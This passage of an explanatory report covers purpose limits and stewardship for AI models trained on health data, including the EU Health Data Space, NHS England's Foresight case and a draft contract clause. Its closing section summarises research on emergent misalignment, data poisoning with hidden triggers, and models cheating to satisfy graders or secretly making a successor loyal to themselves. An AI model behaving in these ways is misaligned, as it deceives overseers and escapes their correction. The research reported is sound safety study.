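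The main argument for these rules is that most of the people at risk are not in the data. Data from a few hundred patients can be enough to estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice has been recorded. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the interest at stake "predictive privacy", because someone can violate it by guessing a fact correctly, even if no data leaks. An applicant cannot opt out of a dataset she was never in. In the heise online interview, Ruschemeier concludes that consent and opt-outs are the wrong instruments here, since patients do not realise that they are also deciding for everyone else. This seems right, and it applies to data trusts too, because trustees who are loyal only to the patients have no duty to the applicant.

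The proposal's first rule requires the model's purpose to be the same as that of the data, but elsewhere Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier ask only that the two be compatible. If the speech model turned out to detect early Parkinson's disease, neurologists could not use it for that under the strict version, but probably could under the looser one. The looser version is more sensible, but it is close to the GDPR test that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise, so it would be an improvement only if a regulator judged compatibility.

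The EU's AI Act also limits some uses of AI models. It bans emotion recognition in the workplace and treats AI used in employment as high-risk. A company selling a depression detector might escape the ban by arguing that depression is an illness rather than an emotion. The high-risk rules depend largely on the purpose that the provider declares. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act does not treat the reuse of a model for a new purpose as a risk in itself.

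### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that general-purpose models have no single purpose. A chatbot may write code, translate letters and discuss symptoms, and the people who wrote its training text had no common purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would include such models and rely on registration and hosted access to control them. That would settle who supervises a chatbot but leave its purpose undefined. Their first rule would effectively ban models trained on web text if it were applied strictly. If developers could declare a purpose as broad as "assisting users", the rule would have almost no effect.

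The objection is weaker for a health steward, because its data often enter a model through fine-tuning. The steward can limit the purpose of the fine-tuned version without restricting the original model. For example, a developer could keep selling its general speech model for dictation, while the copy fine-tuned on psychiatric patients' speech could be used only in clinics.

A second objection is that purpose limits hinder research. Researchers often cannot predict what they will find, and many scholars consider purpose limitation incompatible with exploring large datasets. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that limiting the use of the finished model makes it safer to let researchers explore, and that patients who trust the limit will volunteer more readily. They don't measure this effect, though the million people who opted out of NHS Digital's plan show that mistrust can deprive researchers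 of data. Under their proposal, somebody would still have to find out why each old dataset was collected, which would be easier for a large company than for a hospital research group.

The hardest question is who would check compliance with the limit. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest the EU's AI Office, and Ruschemeier argues in the interview that models are easier to regulate than datasets because they need a certain infrastructure. This is true of training the largest models, but a small speech model can run on an ordinary laptop, and the recruiter's customers may not know that it is part of the screening software. Hosting the model would help more than registering it, because a recruiter without the weights has to request each prediction from the host.

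### The European Health Data Space

No law contains the whole proposal, but the European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space (EU 2025/327) comes closest. It requires hospitals, registries, biobanks and many other holders of health data to make that data available for research and other secondary uses. In each member country, one or more "health data access bodies" decide on applications and issue data permits.

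These bodies are data stewards, but they have little room to bargain. They must issue a permit if the applicant meets the criteria and certain security risks are under control, and their fees must be in proportion to their costs. A steward with a unique rare-disease registry therefore cannot demand whatever terms it likes just because no one else has the data. It must rely on the regulation's limits and any specific conditions it can justify putting in the permit.

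The regulation permits six purposes. Three are only for public bodies: protecting public or occupational health, policymaking and official statistics. The others are education, scientific research and improving care. Research expressly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", but it must contribute to public health or to assessing health technology, or ensure high standards in care, medicines or devices.

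Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) conclude in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* that training an AI model is not in itself a permitted purpose. Their guideline comes from an EU-funded project and is neither binding nor the position of the European Commission. They advise access bodies to ask for evidence of real research, such as a study protocol or ethics approval. A project that mainly trains an existing AI system and adds little new knowledge is a borderline case.

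The regulation also prohibits certain uses of data obtained through a permit:

- decisions that harm people, based on their health data, if these have legal, social, economic or similarly significant effects
- decisions about job offers, worse terms for goods or services (including insurance and credit), and other decisions that discriminate on the basis of the health data
- advertising and marketing
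- developing products or services that may harm individuals, public health or society, such as tobacco or addictive products
- activities that conflict with ethical provisions in national law

According to Andacheh and colleagues, the Commission has clarified that the first prohibition covers decisions by people as well as by machines. A company could not avoid it by having a manager approve each score.

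A permit names the authorised people, describes the purpose in detail and lasts up to ten years. It can be extended once, for up to ten more. Users work in a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal data. They must normally publish their results within 18 months of finishing, and the results may contain only anonymous data. The access body must delete the data within six months of the permit's expiry, but this rule does not mention models trained on the data.

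An access body can penalize a user by revoking their permit and excluding them from the system for up to five years. A user who uses the data for a prohibited purpose or takes personal data out of the secure environment can be fined up to €20 million or, for a business, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, subject to some exceptions, but opting out does not affect permits already issued.

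Most of this has not yet taken effect. Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted* says the regulation entered into force in March 2025. The rules on further use apply to most kinds of data from March 2029, and to the rest, such as genomic data, from March 2031.

### Whether the prohibitions reach someone who has only the model

Suppose the research group trains its speech model under a permit, takes the weights out as anonymous data and sells them to the recruiter. The recruiter has three good arguments that the prohibition on decisions about job offers does not apply, even though it seems to.

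First, the restrictions bind "health data users", but the recruiter has never had a permit. An access body can demand information from users and holders of health data and fine them, but buying a model does not make the recruiter either one. Second, the prohibitions concern data obtained through a permit, and the recruiter has only the model's weights. Third, the regulation prohibits harmful decisions based on people's own health data, and the Commission has clarified that discrimination must be "on the basis of the health data obtained", but the applicant's score comes from patterns in other people's records and a recording of her own voice.

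On the most natural reading, then, the prohibitions do not bind the recruiter. But the seller could face the larger fine if it planned from the start to supply recruiters, because it would then have processed the patients' data for a prohibited use. An access body might also treat the screening tool as a product that may harm individuals.

The case is harder if the group really did train the model for clinical use and decided to sell it three years later. Andacheh and colleagues treat later reuse of research data for marketing as a breach, even if the original access was proper. An access body could try to extend this reasoning to the sale of a model, but the example concerns data. Ruschemeier considers it unclear how anyone could control the onward use of anonymised data, because passing data to a third party is not in itself a prohibited use.

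Andacheh and colleagues focus on screening applications. They suggest asking applicants for a binding declaration not to use the data for prohibited purposes, and they list warning signs such as risk scores that could exclude people from services. For potentially harmful products, they advise access bodies to consider foreseeable later uses, including whether a company could reuse the data elsewhere in its corporate group. It would be worth considering such reuse for every model.

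Screening will catch careless applicants more often than dishonest ones. Andacheh and colleagues describe studies that were presented as research into the causes of cancer but turned out to come from organisations linked to the tobacco industry. They acknowledge that access bodies will have difficulty detecting misuse and may discover it only after the harm is done. The regulation does not specify how long monitoring should last, and the Commission's guidelines on enforcement are not due until March 2032, three years after most of the rules start to apply.

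### Drafting a clause for the speech model

A contract can fill part of this gap, because two parties can agree on limits for a model whether or not it contains personal data. Suppose the hospital is the steward and an outside developer wants to train the speech model. A poor clause might read:

> The Developer shall use the Data for medical research purposes only.

This clause covers the recordings but not the model. It binds only the developer, so a recruiter who buys the model can ignore it. "Medical research" is also so vague that the developer could test the model on job applicants and call it a study of depression at work. Adding "and any models" after "Data" would extend the clause to the model but leave the other two problems unsolved.

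A better version is longer:

> 1. **Purpose.** The Developer may use the Data only to train and test a model that helps clinicians diagnose or treat depression and anxiety disorders in their own patients.
> 2. **Model.** "The Model" means any weights trained on the Data, and any model that someone makes by altering those weights, combining them with others or training on their outputs. These terms apply whether or not the Model contains personal data.
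> 3. **Use.** The Developer may use the Model only for the purpose in paragraph 1. It may not use the Model, alone or inside another system, to inform a decision about anyone's employment, insurance, credit or housing, even with that person's consent.
> 4. **New purposes.** Any other use needs the Steward's written agreement in advance. The Steward will agree only to uses that serve the health care of the person whose speech the Model analyses, or research into such care. It may not agree to a use that paragraph 3 bans even with consent.
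> 5. **Transfer.** The Developer may not publish the weights. It may give the Model, or access to it, only to someone who has signed these terms with the Steward.
> 6. **Records.** The Developer must record who has the Model and what they use it for, and let the Steward inspect these records.
> 7. **Duration.** These terms last for as long as anyone has a copy of the Model, even after the Developer has deleted the Data. If the Developer breaks these terms, it must stop using the Model and delete its copies.

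Paragraph 4 moves the compatibility test from the developer to the steward. It would let neurologists ask to use the model for Parkinson's disease, which a strict version of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would forbid. Paragraph 3 rules out consent because an applicant who needs a job cannot freely refuse.

The clause may also cover too much. If the developer trained its main commercial speech model on the recordings, paragraph 2 would restrict that whole model and everything built on it. Few developers would accept this, so the hospital should insist that the developer fine-tune a separate copy.

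An access body under the European Health Data Space could try to include similar terms in a permit's specific conditions. The ban on publishing weights might conflict with the duty to publish results, although the developer could publish its findings and test scores without the weights. Nobody will know whether such conditions are valid until access bodies start issuing permits and someone challenges one.

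Even the better clause leaves several gaps. It doesn't bind a recruiter who obtains a leaked copy of the model, because the recruiter never signed it. The hospital would struggle to prove that a rival product had learned from the model's outputs. Another company could train its own detector on recordings from elsewhere, perhaps after reading in the group's published paper that long pauses are a sign of depression. And if a doctor uses the model properly and writes "depression" in a patient's notes, an employer who later receives a medical report may act on the diagnosis without the employer or the patient knowing that the model contributed to it.

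## Reviewing a request to train a model

Before handing over data, a steward needs to know what the developer plans to do with it, or it can't write a good purpose limit. NHS England has a review process for this and publishes the minutes. In June 2025 its reviewers questioned a PhD student's request field by field, but a model trained on the records of about 57 million people had already gone ahead, apparently without their review.

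### How NHS England decides

An organisation that wants patient data from NHS England fills in an application form listing the datasets, the purpose, the expected results, any commercial interest, and whether patients' opt-outs apply. Staff check the form against NHS England's standards and can then consult the Advisory Group for Data (AGD), a committee of independent members and NHS England staff. A meeting needs at least five members, three of them independent. The group advises the senior information risk owner, the executive who is accountable for NHS England's handling of data, but cannot approve or reject applications itself. A successful applicant signs a data sharing agreement, and NHS England adds the project to a public register of data uses.

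NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 5 June 2025, illustrates what the group looks for. The group considered six requests from outside organisations. It supported two, supported a third subject to changes, and declined to support the other three as they stood.

One of those three was for a PhD project at the University of Leeds on careers in the NHS. The group asked why the project needed every sensitive field on its list. This is the test of data minimisation, which means giving an applicant no more data than the purpose requires. The group also asked why the university wanted a copy of the data instead of working in NHS England's secure environment, what benefit to health and care a PhD could realistically bring, and what would happen if NHS staff or their unions objected.

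Another was a study of deaths among former professional footballers. The group considered it potentially valuable but advised NHS England to withhold the data until the players had received a leaflet and had a chance to opt out. The group also suggested a trial run, in which NHS England would try to match the players to its records and send the researchers only statistics on how well the matching had worked.

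One document described the third, a study of heart patients, as "research", and another described it as "service evaluation". The label can determine which safeguards apply, because researchers need an ethical review and may have to respect opt-outs that evaluators can ignore.

Applications for GP records are also supposed to go to a second body, the Professional Advisory Group. It includes NHS England's Caldicott Guardian, who is responsible for the confidentiality of patients' information, and members from the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that GPs have a say because each practice is legally the controller of its own records. Ali, who is training as a GP, also describes a proposal to move that control from clinicians to politicians.

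Patients have two ways to opt out. With a "Type 1" objection, a patient tells her GP practice not to share her record for purposes beyond her own care. The national data opt-out covers confidential information that the wider health service would otherwise use for research and planning. Neither is absolute, and NHS England did not apply the national opt-out to data it shared for Covid-19 purposes during the pandemic.

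### What a model adds to the review

The group's usual questions are designed for a study with a particular aim and a set of results at the end. Someone studying heart valves can say why she needs each column of data, but someone training a general model of patients' health can justify every column by saying it might improve the predictions. A reviewer could learn more by asking for evidence, such as how much accuracy the model loses when the developer leaves out the psychiatric records, because the developer doesn't need them if the loss is tiny.

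Public benefit is also harder to judge. A correct table of results has some value even if it is dull, but a model that does no better than a simple formula has very little and carries more risk than the table. The reviewer should therefore ask what the developer will compare the model with.

Other questions hardly arise for a statistical study:

| Question | Statistical study | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
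| What will people do with the result later? | Read it and cite it | Run it on new patients, perhaps for another purpose |
| What if the researchers want to add data? | They apply again for a new analysis | They retrain the model, which may keep its name and its approval |
| Who keeps the result? | It hardly matters once the table is public | It matters for as long as anyone has the weights |
| What if a patient opts out afterwards? | Later analyses leave her out | Her record keeps its influence until someone retrains the model without it |

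The reviewer should ask about the later uses the developer hopes for as well as the use it is applying for now. Developers often discuss these plans openly in their publicity. An approval should specify the model version and datasets it covers, so that retraining the model with added doctors' notes or scans requires a new application. The agreement should specify who holds the weights during the project and what happens to them when it ends. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a strict rule for the most hazardous biological data, under which secure environments would bar the export of raw weights for models trained on it.

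### The Foresight model

Foresight is a generative model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained in NHS England's secure environment. Like the models trained on Epic's Cosmos database, it predicts the next event in a patient's history. Ellershaw (2025), one of the researchers, explains the method in a set of slides titled *Foresight*. The software turns each patient's record into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, operations and other events, drawn from a vocabulary of about 40,000, along with codes for age and date. To make a forecast, the researchers have the model continue one patient's history many times. If 30 out of 100 continuations included a heart attack, they could put the patient's risk at about 30%.

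The model has 243 million weights, which is small by current standards, and training took four days on eight graphics processors. It uses the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models, but the researchers started from random weights instead of Meta's trained ones, so everything the model has learned comes from NHS records.

The records run from November 2018 to December 2023. They are usually said to cover 57 million people, though the researchers' poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million. NHS England called the data "de-identified", but they were pseudonymised, so someone could still recognise a patient. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, gives an example in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), its complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection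 regulator. If a woman has given birth three times, the dates of the births stay in her record. That combination of dates is almost certainly unique, and anyone who recognises it can read the rest of her history.

The data included GP records that NHS England had begun to collect in 2020 for Covid-19 purposes only.

### The case for building it

Most models built during the pandemic predicted one narrow outcome, such as a hospital patient's risk of dying from Covid-19. The lay summary in HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a research register, presents Foresight as a single model that could forecast many outcomes and help identify people who should be vaccinated first. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* adds that data on the whole population lets researchers study minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets tend to miss. When the universities announced the project on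 7 May 2025, they also hoped it would help the NHS intervene before people fell ill. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) called it a pilot study and described what the model "could" do.

NHS England defended the model's safety mainly on the grounds that the data and the trained model stayed in its secure environment, where only approved researchers could use them. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing but had no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, thought that building powerful generative models that protect patients' privacy was an unsolved problem, and that such models should stay under strict NHS control. ZME Science, which relayed comments Rocher made to *New Scientist*, also reported that the model left out the GP records of patients who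 had declined to share them, but not their hospital or vaccination records.

The same article's claim that nobody can remove a person's record from a model after training is too pessimistic for a model like Foresight. If training takes four days, NHS England could delete the weights once a year and have the researchers retrain the model without the records of anyone who has since opted out. It could not do that for copies that other people hold, which is a good reason to settle who holds the weights before approving a request.

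### Approval under an umbrella

Foresight ran under an existing data sharing agreement rather than one of its own. NHS England had made the agreement in 2020 for a programme on Covid-19 and heart disease, led by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. The centre is part of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity that calls itself the national institute for health data science. The agreement gave the programme 49 linked datasets. Researchers with a new idea applied to the programme's own Approvals & Oversight Board, which decided within a month on average. Members of the public took part in these reviews.

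This had advantages in 2020, when a vaccine study could not wait for several committees, and even medConfidential considers it reasonable for the emergency. But the arrangement continued, and more than 100 projects went through it. medConfidential found 18 sets of minutes, from May 2020 to February 2024, in which NHS England's independent advisers discussed the umbrella agreement, including renewals and new member organisations. Foresight, which began in 2023, does not appear in any of them. medConfidential found no sign that the GPs' advisory group had seen Foresight either. The public register had a single entry for the whole programme.

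An umbrella approval can work for a series of similar studies, because a reviewer who has examined the data and the purpose once knows most of what matters about the rest. A generative model is a different kind of product from a study's findings. The advisers had agreed to a programme that would produce findings about Covid-19, but nobody had asked them about a model that could forecast almost any illness.

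The programme was limited to Covid-19 research, but this did not exclude such a model. According to Ellershaw, the researchers planned to test Foresight on the "direct and indirect effects" of Covid-19. One test was to predict patients' outcomes in the 30 days after an infection, which is plainly Covid research. Another was to predict the risk of some 1,500 diseases during 2023. Because the pandemic disrupted nearly all health care, one can call any later illness an indirect effect, so a limit that allows this excludes very little research.

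medConfidential alleges that the Covid restriction was a fig leaf, barely mentioned at the launch and hastily added to web pages after the scandal broke. The second part of this looks exaggerated. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported on 8 May, a day after the announcement and three weeks before the GPs' formal objection, that the model was limited to Covid-19 research. The researchers' ambitions did go further, though. NHS England lists among the team's aims adding doctors' notes, laboratory results and scans, testing the model in other nations, and using it beyond Covid-19. A reviewer who had seen that list in 2023 would have had good reason to ask how much of the project belonged under a Covid agreement.

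### The pause

NHS England told the AGD about Foresight at a meeting on 15 May 2025, eight days after the announcement. According to medConfidential, the minutes of that meeting confirm that the project was "novel".

On 29 May the Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners, emailed NHS England to recommend that it refer itself to the ICO and pause the project in the meantime. NHS England paused the project. By the AGD's next update, on 5 June, NHS England's data protection office was reviewing how the programme had shared data inside the secure environment. NHS England had also told the programme to start no new projects under the umbrella agreement, and it promised to bring the last set of projects, which the programme was already reviewing, to the AGD a week later.

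That meeting, on 12 June, was a rare test of whether the umbrella's board had been as strict as the normal process. According to medConfidential's description of the minutes, the AGD reviewed the pending projects that the board had approved and did not support most of them. The programme then rewrote the applications. medConfidential later reported that the AGD accepted eight projects, but warned NHS England to check any future changes against the Covid-19 rules and advised that each project's application should be transparent about any "creation of data models". The AGD's first review is fairly strong evidence that the board had been more lenient, although the AGD also turns down many ordinary applications the first time, including half of those it saw on 5 June.

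The GPs' committee had influence because practices control the records and had supplied them on a condition, but it had no power to switch anything off. NHS England could act quickly because the model and the researchers' accounts were both on its system.

But the pause came after the researchers had trained the model on the full dataset. It stopped the researchers from using the weights but did not settle whether NHS England should keep or delete them.

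### The complaint and the regulator

medConfidential sent its complaint in July 2025. It did not object to the idea of training such a model, and accepted that the researchers could have done it safely by following the agreed process. Its main allegations were that:

- HDR UK had decided who could use the data, though the agreement did not allow it to pass on access
- neither the AGD nor the GPs' group had reviewed Foresight, despite NHS England's promises
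- NHS England wrongly treated pseudonymised records as if they were no longer personal data
- the project had no plan for showing that the weights did not contain personal data

According to medConfidential, HDR UK responded that NHS England had made all the decisions and that the projects had gone through a proper approval process.

The ICO's conclusions are hard to establish. It was already investigating a complaint from the BMA, but its report does not seem to be public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that it withheld some information when someone requested its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. The fullest account of the findings is in *The Adolescent Health Study* (2026), a long, angry post by medConfidential, one of the complainants, about a different project with some of the same leaders.

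According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, so the complaint against HDR UK did not proceed. The ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was. It also found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules. If this is accurate, NHS England is mainly responsible for the missing review, since it had let another organisation's board do the reviewing and had not checked what that board approved.

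### The preprint and the present position

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about Foresight. According to a passage quoted by medConfidential, they had trained several versions of the model, generated predictions and begun to evaluate them by the time NHS England paused their access. They had not yet asked to take any of these results out of the secure environment, so no one had done an output check.

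medConfidential asks what the universities and two government ministers had based their praise on in May 2025. The question is fair for NHS England, whose case study claims that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". It is less fair for the universities, which had announced a pilot and described their hopes for it. Either way, the public still has no checked evidence that Foresight predicts illness better than the simple statistical model the researchers had chosen for comparison. The expected benefit is as uncertain as it would have been on an application form in 2023.

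The preprint also lists the HDR UK centre as the first contact for anyone who wants access to the data. medConfidential takes this as proof that HDR UK was the gatekeeper after all. A contact address is weak evidence of who makes the decisions, much weaker than the programme's written procedures, under which its board approved or rejected each project.

Foresight is still paused. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), which argues that findings and not models should leave a secure environment, reports that nobody has submitted the project for approval. The rewritten applications show that this route was open to it. The purpose limit that caused the problem may also matter less in future. medConfidential reports that in 2026 a new Direction, a legal instruction to NHS England, authorised wider reuse of the pandemic GP records. A government can therefore loosen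 a statutory custodian's purpose limit after patients' data have been collected, without asking the patients again.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

A decade earlier the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had shared the records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, Google's AI company, under a 2015 agreement. DeepMind used them to develop and test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. The scale of the deal became widely known in 2016, when *New Scientist* reported on it. In July 2017, after a year-long investigation, the ICO ruled that the deal had not complied with data protection law. By then the hospital and DeepMind had replaced it with a new agreement, according to The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*.

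Streams relied on a standard NHS formula, so the ICO did not have to decide what should happen to a model trained on unlawfully shared records. The Royal Free was also in a weaker position than NHS England, because it had sent the records to a company instead of letting the company work on them within the hospital's system.

In both cases, the serious challenge came late and from outsiders. Journalists exposed the Royal Free's deal, and a committee of GPs objected to Foresight after a press release. These cases suggest that a steward should not count on hearing about a model in time, since a developer less interested in publicity than a university might never have announced it. Because both cases became scandals, they can't show how often stewards quietly catch such problems beforehand.

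### Catching the next model earlier

The easiest remedy would be to require a separate application and public register entry for each project that trains a model, even if an umbrella agreement already covers the data. The AGD's advice to make the creation of models transparent in each application is a step towards this. NHS England could also enforce the rule technically. *Foresight-SDE* notes that Foresight needed the first cluster of multiple graphics processors in the secure environment, which someone had to set up. A request for this much computing power is a good sign that a team wants to train a large model, and NHS England could hold the request until it has seen the AGD's advice. This check would miss smaller models, because they can run on ordinary machines.

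In 2026 the AGD stopped saying whether it supported an application and began giving risk-based advice instead. In June 2025 it had still been using an interim framework from February 2023 and pressing NHS England for a permanent way to assess risk. The new form of advice should suit models better, because a reviewer may have no objection to the Covid forecasts but be very worried about an insurer getting the weights, and can't express both in a single verdict. But outsiders lose a simple signal. Anyone could understand that the AGD had not supported most of the umbrella's pending projects, and medConfidential used this to show that the programme's own board had been too lenient. NHS England could much more easily have accepted and then ignored a list of risks and mitigations.

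## Shaping a model's behaviour by choosing its training data

A steward that approves a project still has to decide which records to include in the training data. NHS England's reviewers already trim the lists of data fields that applicants request, mainly to protect privacy, but the choice of data also affects what the model can do. A steward might hope to use that choice to build in a usage norm, meaning a rule about how a model trained on its data should behave or be used.

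Training fits a model to the patterns in its examples, so leaving a subject out mainly limits what the model learns about it, unless related material supplies the missing information. Adding material mainly changes how the model tends to respond. If the examples contain many responses of one kind, the model becomes more likely to respond that way, sometimes in situations that no example covered.

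### Specialised and general models

A steward has the most influence when it supplies all the training data, as NHS England did for Foresight. If NHS England had withheld every psychiatric diagnosis, Foresight could not have predicted any, because its vocabulary would have contained no codes for them.

A general chatbot has already learned about depression from textbooks, news articles and forums before a hospital offers its records. If the hospital's archive contains a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the developer's training data contains 500 billion in total, the archive makes up 0.2% of it. Withholding the archive would make little difference to the model, and so would give the hospital little bargaining power, unless it covered something hard to find elsewhere.

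Fine-tuning falls between these cases. The hospital's records may be a tiny fraction of the model's training data overall, but they can be all of the data in the last stage of training, where a small amount can change a model a lot.

### Leaving material out

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tested the effect of leaving data out of a very large model's training. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during its later training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it removed both kinds of material. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026)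 reports that the company kept the model's general coding skills.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts per task to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

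The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that attacking software takes much the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. Another is that Moonshot made the cuts late. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. A hospital whose records enter a general model through fine-tuning likewise cannot remove what that model has already learned.

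Health records overlap in a similar way. If a steward deletes every diagnosis of depression but leaves in the prescriptions for antidepressants, a model can still identify many of the same patients. Withholding data works best for information that nothing else in the mix implies, such as the symptoms of a disease that only one registry records. (Whether an omission survives somebody else's fine-tuning is a separate problem.)

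### Adding text about good behaviour

Adding material can have a larger effect than removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more also learned from invented articles, stories and textbook chapters, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

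They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that the people responsible for the AI would not want it. In one scenario, the AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

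| Pretraining text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples worked better than filtering and also helped in situations they did not describe. Much of the benefit remained after the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. The main weakness is that the test involved choosing the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task. These small models could not have attempted such a task.

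Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted a short note into each of about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set, rather than adding whole documents. In each note, written in the first person, an assistant judged the text by a written set of values. Their larger models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the notes throughout pretraining followed the values better and made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the notes had not targeted.

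The two teams' findings on timing differ. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents in roughly the last tenth of pretraining. When Minder and colleagues added their notes only at the end, the models became better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, but barely better at following the values. On the dilemmas, early notes beat late ones by about 19 percentage points. The methods differ too much to show which timing works better in general. The answer matters to stewards because they seldom have any say over a general model's pretraining.

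Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closer to a steward's problem in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, where they tried to teach models a set of rules. The largest model had about 110 billion weights. They invented a business that sends out trading ships and wrote a charter of seven rules for choosing a ship. They trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice, so the examples did not reveal which one mattered.

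When the researchers later made profit and the charter conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

Describing a rule was also much less effective than demonstrating it. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. The model learned those five fully but followed the other two only 53% of the time. A model that had never read about the charter followed those two 19% of the time. That benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of the two rules with descriptions.

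A steward could ask a developer to add training text explaining that the model is not for insurers. On this evidence, the model might well learn to recite the rule, and the steward might wrongly conclude that the model follows it.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Fine-tuning data can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with its subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In one answer, the fine-tuned model recommended a hitman to someone tired of her husband. The researchers call this emergent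 misalignment.

Other teams have produced the effect with different material. Betley and colleagues describe three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, risky investments and extreme sports, which led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. In one medical example, the assistant tells a parent to give vinegar to a child who may have swallowed bleach. A steward that licenses an archive of patients' questions and doctors' answers therefore has to consider whether mistakes in it could cause wider misalignment, as well as whether a chatbot will repeat them.

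The same insecure code did not cause similar misalignment when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This suggests that a steward should keep any notes that mark an answer as a known error, because without them the answer looks like an example to follow.

The effect was almost absent in weaker models but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, so a developer that tests a dataset on a small, cheap model could miss a problem that appears in the model it plans to sell. These findings do not apply directly to a model like the admissions predictor, which outputs only a probability. Bad data can make that probability wrong, but it cannot make the model give violent advice.

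### Why screening the data is not enough

A steward can inspect its data and remove anything harmful, but data that passes a safety screen can still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. The steward may miss the problem even if it trains a test model on the data, because the data's effect can depend on what the developer mixes with it.

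Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make harmful data more effective. In one experiment, they told a model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. They then fine-tuned another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 more, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

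The effect also appeared in experiments that did not use text written by another model. In the table, "poisoned" is the standard term for examples that carry the unwanted trait. The last two columns show how often the trait appeared when the test included the poisoned examples' distinguishing mark (the name Michael or, for images, a white patch in the corner).

| Unwanted trait | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Poisoned only | With clean data |
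|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misreading a handwritten digit as a 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name Michael and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model cannot learn from those lists alone which of the two goes with German. It tends to link German to the task, and so shows no sign of German when someone asks for a story. The clean lists contain the same task without Michael or any trace of German. With them included, only the name can explain the difference, so the model links German to the name, which can appear in any question.

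They found a smaller effect with more worrying data, in which an assistant cheats on tasks when instructed only to satisfy the grader. A model trained on this data alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When honest answers under a normal instruction made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal instruction hardly changed, so a tester who used only that instruction would have missed the increase.

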